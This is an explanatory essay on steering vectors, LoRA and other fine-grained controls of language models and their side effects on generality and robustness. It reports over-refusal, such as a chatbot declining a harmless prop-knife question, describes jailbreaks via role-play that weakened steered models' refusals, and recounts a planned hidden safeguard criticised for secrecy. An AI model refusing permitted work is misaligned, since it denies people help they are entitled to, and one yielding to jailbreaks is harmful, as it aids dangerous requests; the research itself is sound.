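# Whether AI models can be controlled in fine detail without losing generality or robustness

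## What fine-grained control means and what it might cost

Fine-grained control of an AI model means changing one specified behaviour, to a specified degree or in a specified form, and leaving everything else as it was. The specification can be as loose as "refuse less" or as tight as "refuse less about stage props". Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, want this control because a model that works well overall still has particular behaviours they would like to correct. Their methods range from rewording the model's instructions to adding numbers to its internal state while it runs. Each method can also change behaviours they meant to leave alone. The model may lose some of its generality, the breadth of tasks and situations in which it performs well. Its behaviour may also become less robust, meaning that it changes when inputs differ from those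 the developers built or tested it on, including inputs from attackers.

In an example from Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), a user asks a chatbot how to create a realistic-looking prop knife for a play, and the chatbot declines. Its developers trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but it also refuses this harmless one, which researchers call over-refusal. The developers want the model to answer the prop question and still refuse to explain how to make a bomb. But a change that makes it more willing to answer about props might also make it more willing to answer about bombs. This might happen only when the request is part of a role-play about an all-knowing character, a case the developers might not have tested. The change might also leave the refusals intact but make the model worse at arithmetic.

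Over-refusal still occurs in current products. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026, asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, to a weaker one. The cause was a separate classifier that screens requests, which a company can adjust without changing the model. In the prop-knife case, the model itself refuses, so the fix has to change either the model or the text it reads.

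### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of layers that pass information through a "residual stream", a running sum that starts as the numbers representing the token. Each layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and starts again.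 Anything in the stream stays there for later layers to read unless one of them removes it. This matters for control because later layers can read a vector that an engineer adds at layer 16 just as they read layer 16's own output.

Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer computes. Unlike activations, which change with every input, weights stay fixed until someone changes them. Fine-tuning changes them by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less memory and computation. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to a weight matrix. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA update of rank 8 trains only 65,536.

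### Where a developer can intervene

The simplest place to make a change is the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers usually put ahead of the user's conversation. They could add a line there about stage props. Such instructions have measurable effects. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 with no system prompt responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. With the claude.ai system prompt, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of benign ones.

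A developer can also change the activations while the model runs, which leaves the weights alone and is easy to undo. A change to the weights, made by fine-tuning or by a directly computed edit, lasts until someone reverses it. The developer could instead change the training data, for example by adding harmless questions that sound alarming, with proper answers, before the model learns to refuse at all. Or they could change the model's design, for instance by giving refusal its own component that an operator can turn down.

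When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to use several of these methods in the live product to make the model less useful for building frontier language models. The original system card, the company's published account of the model's testing and safeguards, listed "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The last of these is a family of methods that includes LoRA. In a further passage, reproduced in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, the company claimed fine-grained control, saying it expected "minimal behavioral impact" on anything else. Users would not have seen the safeguard working, and critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what they ask or make clear that it won't. Two days after the launch, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described a visible switch to another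 model instead. The dispute was mainly about secrecy and did not settle whether the side effects would have been minimal.

### How to make a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. The commonest recipe needs only averages. For the prop-knife problem, Goyal and Daumé collect harmless questions paired with helpful answers, and alarming-sounding harmless questions paired with refusals. They run both sets through the model and record the activations. The mean activation on examples with the wanted behaviour, minus the mean on examples without it, is the vector:

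$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x)$$

Here $D_+$ and $D_-$ are the two sets and $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer for example $x$. While the model answers a new question, the developer replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$, the steering strength, sets how hard to push. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a mean of (3, 1) on helpful answers and (1, 1) on refusals. Then $v$ is (2, 0), and at a strength of 0.5 an activation of (0, 4) becomes (1, 4). The number on which the two sets agreed stays as it was.

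*AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that real sets often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, and that the vector may then encode those differences. For example, refusals tend to be shorter than helpful answers. If the second mean in the example had been (1, 0), the vector would be (2, 1), and steering would also change the second number, whatever it represented. Researchers guard against this by building more closely matched pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions and gives the model the same question twice, changing only the answer at the end. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) also shuffles which option carries the letter A, so that the vector does not encode "answer A".

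*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes several variants of the recipe. Activation Addition takes a single pair of prompts and adds the difference at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the result at every position during generation. Representation Engineering uses the main axis of variation among the differences instead of their mean. Scaling also varies. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) scales every vector to length one, so that $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the push, whereas a plain difference of means keeps its original length. The same value of $\alpha$ may therefore produce pushes of different sizes in different papers.

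### Efficacy and specificity

Goyal and Daumé evaluate an intervention by its efficacy and specificity. Efficacy is how much the intervention changes the targeted behaviour. For the prop knife, it is the increase in the share of alarming-sounding harmless questions that the model answers. Specificity is how well the intervention leaves everything else unchanged, and they divide it into three types.

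General specificity means that the steered model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities. It should still explain clearly why water matters to human life, and still do sums. Control specificity means that the model keeps behaviours closely related to the target, so it should still refuse a plain request for bomb instructions. Robust specificity means that it should also refuse when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile, such as when the bomb request follows the role-play about the all-knowing character. That role-play is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

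They score each kind as a difference,

$$\Delta = m(M') - m(M)$$

where $M$ is the original model, $M'$ the steered one and $m$ some measure for which higher is better. A large negative $\Delta$ is a side effect.

The division is useful because a method can do well on one score and badly on another. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested steering on audio models and found that it reduced over-refusal somewhat but could also reduce proper refusals, which is a failure of control specificity. In Goyal and Daumé's own tests, the models mostly kept refusing plain harmful requests but refused less often under jailbreaks. Earlier work would mostly have missed this drop. Of the twelve methods and benchmarks Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight included checks on fluency or benchmark scores, two included checks on a closely related behaviour, and none included tests of whether that behaviour persisted under unfamiliar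 or hostile inputs.

### What the usual measures can miss

Researchers often measure general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The model only has to pick a letter, so its score can hold steady even if its longer answers start to ramble. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires written working and so detects some of this decline, but its grading depends on how the answer is formatted. In Goyal and Daumé's results, the small model Gemma-2-2B scores 0.00 on GSM8K before any steering, mainly because it ignores the formatting instructions. Every steering method then shows a change of 0.00, which is not evidence that steering is harmless, because the score could not have fallen. Goyal and Daumé also graded the answers more leniently and still found steered and unsteered models comparable, which is more informative.

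Perplexity stands in for fluency. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

or roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model would be choosing among at each step. Low values mean predictable text. A fluent falsehood is predictable, and so is the same sentence over and over, so perplexity can miss both.

The simple way to count refusals is to search each reply for phrases like "I am sorry", but this counts gibberish as compliance. It can also count a reply as a refusal when the model still gives help. Anthropic, for example, describes Fable 5.1 declining to name a drug dose and then giving specific details on how to make the injection safer. Goyal and Daumé therefore add a second model trained to detect harmful content.

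Many newer studies have a language model judge everything. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) used one to score each output from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. A judge from a different model family rescored a subset, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. That is good agreement, but two judges can share a bias, such as favouring long answers. Ong and colleagues checked for length bias and found that length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects.

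How much generality a model loses also depends on what counts as ability. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One included answers from the weaker model that replaces it when the safety filter triggers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. By the stricter measure, over-refusal is itself a loss of generality, and reducing it would raise the score.

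### Generality and generalisation

Generality is a property of the whole model, whereas generalisation here means that a controlled behaviour extends to new cases. For example, a model that has learned to answer questions about prop knives might also answer questions about stage explosions. One steering vector might correct the model's answers only on the kinds of question it was built from, without harming its other abilities. Another might work on every new harmless question but make the model worse at mathematics. Goyal and Daumé test for generalisation by building vectors from one collection of alarming-sounding questions and trying them on a different one.

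They also distinguish this from robust specificity, and the two may conflict. The more broadly a model's new willingness to answer spreads, the more likely it seems to extend to disguised harmful requests. This is a guess based on the definitions and needs evidence.

### No cost, or little cost

"Without losing generality or robustness" can mean two things. The strict meaning is that a method changes one behaviour with no loss elsewhere. One reliable side effect is enough to refute this for a given intervention, and no finite set of tests could prove it. A test can also miss a real change or find one that is not statistically significant. In one of Goyal and Daumé's runs, a difference-of-means vector lowered the MMLU accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.55 to 0.48, but the drop was not statistically significant.

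A more practical question is whether developers can keep any loss of generality or robustness too small to matter, which depends on who is using the model and for what. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares it with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on requests to a coding agent. Refusals of malicious requests rose from 76.60% to 92.37%, while success on benign and dual-use requests, which the model should help with, fell from 97.33% to 91.55%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a single intervention, but it illustrates the tradeoff developers have to weigh. With equal numbers of both kinds of request, the gain is nearly three times the loss. With three permitted requests for every malicious one, the loss is slightly larger, if a needless refusal counts as much as complying with a malicious request. Most people would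 say it counts for less, but a benchmark can't settle how much less.

How much steering degrades a model also depends on the steering strength, $\alpha$. Ong and colleagues found that excessive steering often produces degenerate text, so before measuring side effects, they looked for the widest range of strengths at which each vector avoided this problem. Any claim that steering does little damage applies to some range of strengths, whether or not the author states it.

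## Why steering disturbs other abilities, and how the cost grows with strength

Researchers noticed early on that steering can hurt a model. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* (2024), written by a group that had run several steering studies, reported that the vectors tended to degrade performance, often badly, and that many other studies didn't check for this or used measures that understated the loss. It isn't obvious why a vector built from answers about stage props, for example, would make a model worse at arithmetic. How the damage grows with steering strength also matters. Weak steering would offer no better trade-off than strong steering if halving the strength halved the damage, but it could be nearly harmless if halving the strength cut the damage to a quarter.

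### Concepts as directions

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a trained model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activation space. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) takes two more precise claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. The first, "composition as addition," is that a model combines concepts by adding their vectors, so it represents feedback in an informal style as a feedback vector plus an informality vector. The second, "intensity as scaling," is that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present, so the model adds a shorter Monday vector if a text only hints that today is Monday.

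Steering relies on both claims, since adding $v$ is supposed to add the behaviour and increasing the strength is supposed to add more of it. A researcher can measure how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction, which we call the concept's reading. If the directions for all concepts were perpendicular, adding one of them would not change the readings for the others.

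Concept directions can't all be perpendicular if there are more concepts than dimensions, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the idea that a model stores the extra features anyway, in directions that are almost perpendicular, with some interference between them. In November 2026, researchers were still arguing about how far this applies to single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found neurons easier to interpret than earlier work had suggested. But even Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where developers usually add steering vectors.

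The interference is easy to calculate. Let $u$ and $w$ be directions of length one, with a cosine of 0.2 between them. Adding 5 units of $u$ to an activation $h$ changes the reading of $w$ to

$$(h + 5u)\cdot w = h\cdot w + 5 \times 0.2 = h\cdot w + 1.$$

If a developer wants to change only one concept, but its direction has a cosine of 0.2 with that of a second concept, steering by 5 units along the first direction also moves the second concept by 1. Steering by 10 units moves it by 2. With a cosine of -0.2, the second concept would move by the same amounts in the opposite direction.

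Most overlaps are probably smaller than this. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size, so 5 units of one would shift the other by about 0.08. That shift hardly matters by itself, but steering shifts a very large number of readings at once. Related concepts probably overlap more than random directions do. For example, willingness to discuss a prop knife and willingness to discuss a real one could easily share a good part of their directions. In ordinary use, the overlaps cause little interference if only a few concepts are active at a time, each at a modest size, but a steering vector can be much larger than anything that occurred in training.

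### Linear gain, quadratic loss

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) proved two theorems about the size of steering's effect, one for the target behaviour and one for other abilities. They measure the target behaviour by a score $B$, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which runs from -1 to 1. They measure other abilities by the probability $P$ that the model correctly answers an unrelated question. They add vectors at several layers and write $r$ for the steering strength.

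The theorem about the target needs two assumptions. The change that steering makes in the model's last layer has to grow in proportion to $r$, with some constant $\lambda$. Along the direction of that change, every aligned answer has to lie at least a distance $\Delta$ beyond every misaligned one. Then, if the score without steering is $B_0$,

$$B(r) \ge \tanh(\Delta\lambda r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0).$$

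The hyperbolic tangent is an S-shaped curve that runs from -1 to 1 and is nearly straight in the middle. So the guaranteed score rises about linearly at first, unless the model starts very close to -1, in which case the first few units of strength barely raise it.

For unrelated questions, Wolf and colleagues keep the assumption about $\lambda$ but replace the other one. They suppose that the change is random with respect to the answers the model considers likely. It raises some answers and lowers others, with variance $\sigma^2$, and it takes no account of which one is correct. If there are $T$ likely answers, which together hold a share $1-\epsilon$ of the probability, then with probability $1 - 2/T$

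$$P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\kappa\,(1-\epsilon)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda\sigma\beta)^2 r^2\right)}.$$

$P_0$ is the probability of a correct answer without steering. The constant $\beta$ depends on the question and reflects how far the random pushes move wrong answers relative to the right one. The constant $\kappa$, which the paper writes as $\alpha$, measures how tight the bound is.

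The loss grows roughly with the square of the steering strength because of how models turn scores into probabilities. A model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.90 and two wrong ones have 0.05 each. If steering raises one wrong answer's logit by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5, the changes don't cancel, because the exponential rises more for the first than it falls for the second. The right answer's probability drops to about 0.89. If the logits change by 1 instead, it drops to about 0.85, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the loss, from 1.1 percentage points to 4.6.

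To see both bounds together, suppose a model gives misaligned answers three times out of four, so $B_0 = -0.5$, and answers unrelated questions correctly with probability 0.9. Let $\Delta = \lambda = 1$, $\sigma\beta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0$.

| Steering strength $r$ | Behaviour score, at least | Correct answers, at most ($\kappa = 1$) | Correct answers, at most ($\kappa = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
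| 0 | -0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Most of the gain occurs by $r = 2$, before most of the loss occurs. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the gain from steering outweighs the loss within a range of small strengths.

That conclusion seems plausible, but the theorems support it less than the table suggests. The $\kappa = 1$ column is an idealisation, because $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.5 by definition. At $\kappa = 0.5$ the bound stays above the original 0.90 until $r$ passes about 2.8, so up to that point the theorem doesn't establish any loss. It doesn't rule out a large loss either, because it gives only an upper bound on correct answers, and the true figure could be far lower. The theorem shows that steering eventually does harm for most questions if the assumptions hold, but the evidence on whether weak steering does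 little harm has to come from the experiments.

The first theorem also differs from its proof, which ends with $\Delta\lambda/2$ instead of $\Delta\lambda$. With the smaller constant, steering must be twice as strong to reach the same behaviour score. In the example, the score would reach 0.90 at $r = 4$, where the idealised bound on correct answers is 0.75 instead of 0.86. The curves keep their shapes, but reaching a given behaviour score lowers the bound further.

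Wolf and colleagues also prove that for any prompt, even a hostile one, a large enough $r$ produces an aligned answer. This result assumes the clean separation between aligned and misaligned answers. They prove a second version that allows a few misaligned answers on the wrong side, but it holds only up to a maximum strength. The score also has only two values, so a garbled reply has to count as either aligned or misaligned. A garbled reply to a request for bomb instructions might well count as aligned, since it doesn't fulfil the request.

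### Testing the bounds

Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, a model without safety training, towards harmlessness and away from racism. They steered the chat version, which has safety training, in the opposite directions. Each vector came from 128 pairs of contrasting texts. They scored behaviour on 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements, and general ability on questions from the MMLU exam about international law, medical genetics and school computer science.

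The behaviour score followed an S-shaped curve in every case. By $r = 2.5$ it had changed sign, while the probability of a correct exam answer had fallen only moderately. That probability peaked near zero steering and fell roughly as a parabola on both sides, as did the chat model's score on a set of programming problems. Under very strong steering, the probability of a correct exam answer approached 0.25, the level expected from guessing among four options.

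The constants agree less well than the shapes. Fitting the behaviour curves gives $\Delta\lambda$ between 0.5 and 3, whereas measuring the separation of answers inside the model gives 0.1 to 0.4. Wolf and colleagues attribute this gap to their direct measurement covering the whole range of strengths, when most of the change in behaviour happens in one part of it. The two methods agree more closely on $\lambda\sigma\beta$, with 0.33 to 0.66 from the curves and 0.1 to 0.4 from direct measurement. The theorems therefore describe the general course of the tradeoff, but a developer couldn't use them to predict how much a particular vector would disturb other abilities without measuring it.

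They also tested the randomness assumption. For each exam question, they took the ten most likely tokens, which usually account for over 90% of the probability, and measured how much steering changed each token's logit relative to that of the correct answer. Pooled over many questions, these changes were approximately normally distributed, with a spread that grew in proportion to $r$. Some wrong answers rose relative to the correct one and others fell.

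This is good evidence that the effects go both ways, but weaker evidence that they are random. Steering could consistently hurt one kind of question and help another, and the pooled results would still form the same bell curve. There is also little reason to expect a vector for racism to push answers on a multiple-choice law exam in any consistent direction. Later studies, which looked at how models behave as well as at exam answers, found structured side effects.

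The loss grows differently when steering consistently pushes against the right answer. In the earlier example, where the model has a 0.90 chance of answering correctly, lowering the right answer's logit by 0.5 against both wrong ones reduces that chance to about 0.85. This is roughly five times the loss from random pushes of the same size, and halving the push only about halves it. If a steering vector systematically weakens some neighbouring behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, the harm therefore begins at the lowest strengths, with no range in which it is negligible.

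### Vectors, LoRA and weight changes as one family

Steering is not the only method with this kind of tradeoff. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, compare it with LoRA and with local weight fine-tuning, which trains only a chosen part of the network. Much of a transformer layer consists of operations that multiply an input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and add a fixed vector $b$. All three methods change this operation to

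$$(W + r\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + r\,\Delta b).$$

A steering vector changes only $b$, so every input gets the same push. LoRA changes only $W$, by adding the product of its two thin matrices, so the push depends on the input. Local fine-tuning can change both. The multiplier $r$ is normally 1 for the trained methods, but a developer can raise or lower it after training.

A widely read blog post from 2026 described how GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, had made a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by writing a program that edited its weights without any training. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to steering. It pushes activations along one fixed direction, which Astra had built to separate repetitive text from normal text, by an amount that depends linearly on the current activation.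 A weight change of the form $\Delta W = v s^\top$ does this, since $\Delta W h = (s \cdot h)\,v$, where $v$ is the direction of the push and $s \cdot h$ is its strength.

Methods that share the same algebra can still differ in how much they disturb other abilities. To compare them, Xu and colleagues separate preference from utility, which are often measured together. Preference is how much the model leans towards the target concept, and utility is whether it produces a coherent answer to the task. For a restaurant review with positive sentiment as the target, "the food was excellent" and "the food was terrible" differ in preference but have the same utility. A jumble of sentiment words and a Python script both have low utility, because neither is a coherent review.

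They take a pair of matched answers, $A_p$ with the concept and $A_n$ with its opposite, and calculate the model's probability of each. Then

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_p)+P(A_n)}{1-P(A_p)-P(A_n)}.$$

Suppose steering changes the probability of the wanted answer from 0.30 to 0.18 and that of its opposite from 0.10 to 0.02. (Whole sentences have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) Preference doubles from 1.10 to 2.20, but utility falls from -0.41 to -1.39 because the combined probability of the two answers drops from 0.40 to 0.20. The wanted answer is now less likely, even though its advantage over the opposite has grown, so someone who looked only at outputs might conclude that the vector didn't work.

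The measure counts everything outside the pair as failure, so utility goes down even if steering moves the model to a different but equally good positive review. Separating preference from utility depends on treating them as independent, which Xu and colleagues justify by assuming that concept directions are perpendicular. Under superposition, that assumption can be only approximately true.

The comparison used two chat models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with test sets on psychopathic tendencies, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. Vectors, LoRA and local fine-tuning produced similar curves. Preference rose linearly at low strength, then curved and flattened out. Utility was highest near zero strength and stayed close to its peak over a narrow range before declining. So replacing a steering vector with a LoRA update doesn't remove the tradeoff,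 at least when the developer scales up the update in the same way.

Wolf and colleagues had suggested that fine-tuning, unlike steering, doesn't have to add random noise to other behaviours. Steering takes one large step in one direction, whereas fine-tuning takes many small steps and can correct for several behaviours along the way. The two views are compatible, because training may find a better direction even if strengthening the result afterwards can still do damage.

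### Activations the model has never met

The noise account requires only that directions overlap, even if the activation itself is not unusual. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the decline to activations unlike those the model was trained on. They assume that when a model handles an input well, its activations lie on or near a thin, curved region of the activation space, which they call the activation manifold. During training, the later layers learn to process activations from that region. These layers still work after a small push, which keeps the activation on or close to the manifold, but their output becomes unreliable when a large push moves the activation far from it.

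They express this as a validity factor $D(r)$, which is at most 1 and falls as steering moves the activation away from the manifold:

$$D(r) = \left(1 + \frac{(r - r_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, $L$ sets how far steering can go before the decline becomes serious, and $p$ sets how steep the decline is. The constants are separate for positive and negative steering. Utility is a constant times $D(r)$, plus an offset. Preference is an increasing linear function of $r$ multiplied by $D(r)$, plus an offset.

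For example, suppose $r_0 = 0$, $L = 16$, $p = 1$, the preference line is $r$, and utility before steering is 3. At strength 1, $D$ is 0.94, so preference is 0.94 and utility is 2.8. At strength 4, $D$ is 0.5, preference is 2, and utility is 1.5. At strength 8, $D$ is 0.2, utility is 0.6, and preference has fallen to 1.6, so past a certain strength, more steering reduces the preference it is meant to increase.

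The formulas fit the measured curves closely. $R^2$, the share of variation that a curve explains, is above 0.95 in most settings, and its lowest value is 0.83, for one LoRA method on the psychopathy test. This close fit is weaker evidence for the manifold explanation than it appears. Each preference curve has nine adjustable constants, and a function that flexible would fit most smooth curves with a single hump. The formula also doesn't include a measured distance from the manifold, only constants chosen to match the results. The fits show that the decline is regular, and the manifold remains a reasonable guess about its cause.

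Steering can also weaken other information when its direction overlaps with none of it, and this explanation doesn't require any guess about the manifold. Transformers usually rescale an activation to a standard size before a layer processes it, a step that Xu and colleagues leave out to keep the algebra simple. Suppose an activation has length 10. If a developer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the original activation's contribution after rescaling is only half a per cent smaller than it would be without steering. If the added vector has length 10, the sum has length 14.1, and the original contribution shrinks to 71% of what it would be. The effect is again slight at first and then grows quickly.

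Both explanations predict that damage grows in the same way at low strength, since $D(r)$ also falls with the square of the distance from its peak, but they suggest different remedies. If overlap causes the damage, the developer should choose a direction that overlaps less with whatever needs protecting, as methods that minimise collateral damage aim to do. If the activation has moved too far from normal, the developer should limit how far it can move. Both explanations could easily be true of the same model.

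### Training a vector to cost less

Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design a training objective called SPLIT. It replaces the difference-of-means recipe with a vector, or a weight update, that an optimiser adjusts step by step to minimise

$$\lambda_p \mathcal{L}_p + \lambda_n \mathcal{L}_n + \gamma \max\bigl(0,\; \theta - (\mathcal{L}_n - \mathcal{L}_p)\bigr).$$

$\mathcal{L}_p$ and $\mathcal{L}_n$ are the negative log-probabilities of the answers with and without the concept, and the other letters are settings. The first two terms protect utility by keeping both answers likely. The answer the model is supposed to avoid is still a good restaurant review apart from its sentiment, so keeping it likely preserves the ability to write reviews. The last term rewards a preference for the wanted answer, but only until the gap between the two answers reaches $\theta$.

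On AxBench, a language model rated each output on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2. For vectors on Gemma, the difference of means scored 1.06, ordinary supervised training 1.45, the earlier preference-based method RePS 1.56, and SPLIT 1.65. On Qwen, the scores were 1.00, 1.58, 1.64 and 1.65, in the same order. RePS narrowly beat SPLIT on Gemma for both LoRA (1.65 to 1.64) and local fine-tuning (1.64 to 1.62).

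So the big improvement comes from training the vector at all. SPLIT's lead over RePS is mostly small, though with LoRA on Qwen, SPLIT scored 1.64 to RePS's 1.40. The combined score would detect a vector that makes text ramble, but it doesn't test other things a developer would want to know, such as whether the model can still do mathematics or still refuses harmful requests. Xu and colleagues say that they mainly studied attributes such as sentiment and style, and that safety-critical content remains largely unexplored.

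### Base models and chat models

How much steering reduces fluency also seems to depend on the kind of model. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested four models from the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model had a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, as chatbots do. They tried three steering methods alongside prompting and a small LoRA fine-tune.

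The main task was to make a concept appear in the models' text. The researchers picked 60 concepts, such as carrots or the colour red, and collected 400 sentences about each to build the interventions. They then gave the models neutral prompts like "tell a story" and generated 1,000 short continuations for every combination of concept, method and model. A large language model rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and following the prompt. The researchers also rated 1,200 of them without knowing where they came from. Their ratings agreed well with the language model's on the concept, reasonably well on fluency, and much less on whether the text followed the prompt.

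When steering worked in base models, it made the text much less fluent, and much of the damage was repetition. One steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. That output is full of the target concept but useless as a story, which is close to what one would expect from the preference and utility curves at high strength. Contrastive Activation Addition, the simplest of the three steering methods, best balanced the concept and fluency, but prompting and fine-tuning did better than all three on both.

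The instruction-tuned versions behaved very differently. They stayed almost perfectly fluent under steering, but the concept was barely more present than without it, and most outputs looked just like those of the unsteered model. For example, an instruction-tuned model steered toward carrots and asked to imagine a world would describe a good one without including carrots. A report that steering did no harm to a chatbot is therefore not very informative unless it includes a measure of how well the steering worked.

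Some instruction-tuned models can be steered, including both that Xu and colleagues tested. Trained vectors raised the judged presence of a concept from below 0.5 to above 1.8 out of 2, and even the plain difference of means raised it from 0.48 to 1.16 in Gemma. Macocco and colleagues used different models, concepts and places to intervene, so it is hard to say why the results differ. Stronger steering, or steering at another layer, might have worked on their models, but it might also have reduced fluency.

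The ranking of methods also changed with the task. When the aim was to remove toxic language rather than add a concept, all the steering methods beat prompting and fine-tuning, often by a wide margin, and instruction-tuned models did respond to some extent. Macocco and colleagues only tried to remove toxicity, so this may not hold for removing other things.

Across their experiments, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with judged fluency. It missed repetition, and it was high for some writing that was fluent but unusual. The number of different words divided by the total number of words did much better, with a correlation of 0.81. This measure worked because the usual failure here was repetition, and it might miss subtler damage from a better steering method.

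### One direction, four behaviours

Two results from 2026 cast doubt on the assumption behind everything so far, that a direction keeps its meaning as the strength changes. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) starts from the observation that the same vector can work on one input and fail on the next, which is surprising if each concept has a single direction that applies everywhere. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) examined steering vectors for 950 concepts on the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. If a vector encodes a concept, the matching feature should be among its largest parts. It was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The autoencoder might partly explain this result, but a vector can evidently steer towards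 a concept without containing the feature researchers have labelled with its name.

Hewitt looked for a counterexample to the "intensity as scaling" hypothesis, which holds that a longer steering vector gives more of the same behaviour. In one experiment, he used gradient descent to train a single vector to do a different task at each of four strengths. One task was to make the model's responses negative in sentiment. At each strength, the vector steered only for that strength's task, so making it longer changed the behaviour rather than intensifying it.

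In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two steering vectors, each of which worked well for its own task. When he added them together, the sum steered the model toward an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined their effects, the result should have been a mixture of the first two tasks.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. They were trained to produce strange behaviour, and in a space with thousands of dimensions an optimiser may find directions that the model would never use itself. A difference of means comes from the model's own activations on real text, so it might still behave as the hypothesis predicts. Hewitt sees no reason to call averages more natural, since an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also a strange object. He cites several studies in which trained vectors steer better than averages while preserving quality and interfering less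 with other behaviours. He allows that a precise definition of naturalness might exclude his examples, and asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to provide one.

The reply works well against anyone who wants to use trained vectors in practice, as the SPLIT results suggest they should. But part of the objection survives, because Hewitt deliberately trained for four behaviours, and there is no particular reason to expect a vector trained for one to produce three more. His experiments show that such directions exist in ordinary language models, but not how often a developer would find one by accident. He also accepts that linear structure is common in these models and that some directions may really be linear, but he objects to relying on that structure.

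The tradeoff curves depend to some extent on the effect of steering growing in proportion to its strength. Wolf and colleagues need the change in the last layer to keep separating aligned from misaligned answers as the steering strength $r$ grows, but the change grew in proportion to $r$ only while $r was fairly small. Xu and colleagues also found straight lines only at low strength. A developer who has tested a vector at strengths 1 and 4 therefore can't assume from these results that the effect at strength 2 will fall in between, or that two vectors that are safe separately will be safe together. Hewitt recommends strong evaluations instead, which here would mean testing each strength and combination the developer intends to use.

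## Which other behaviours change when one is steered

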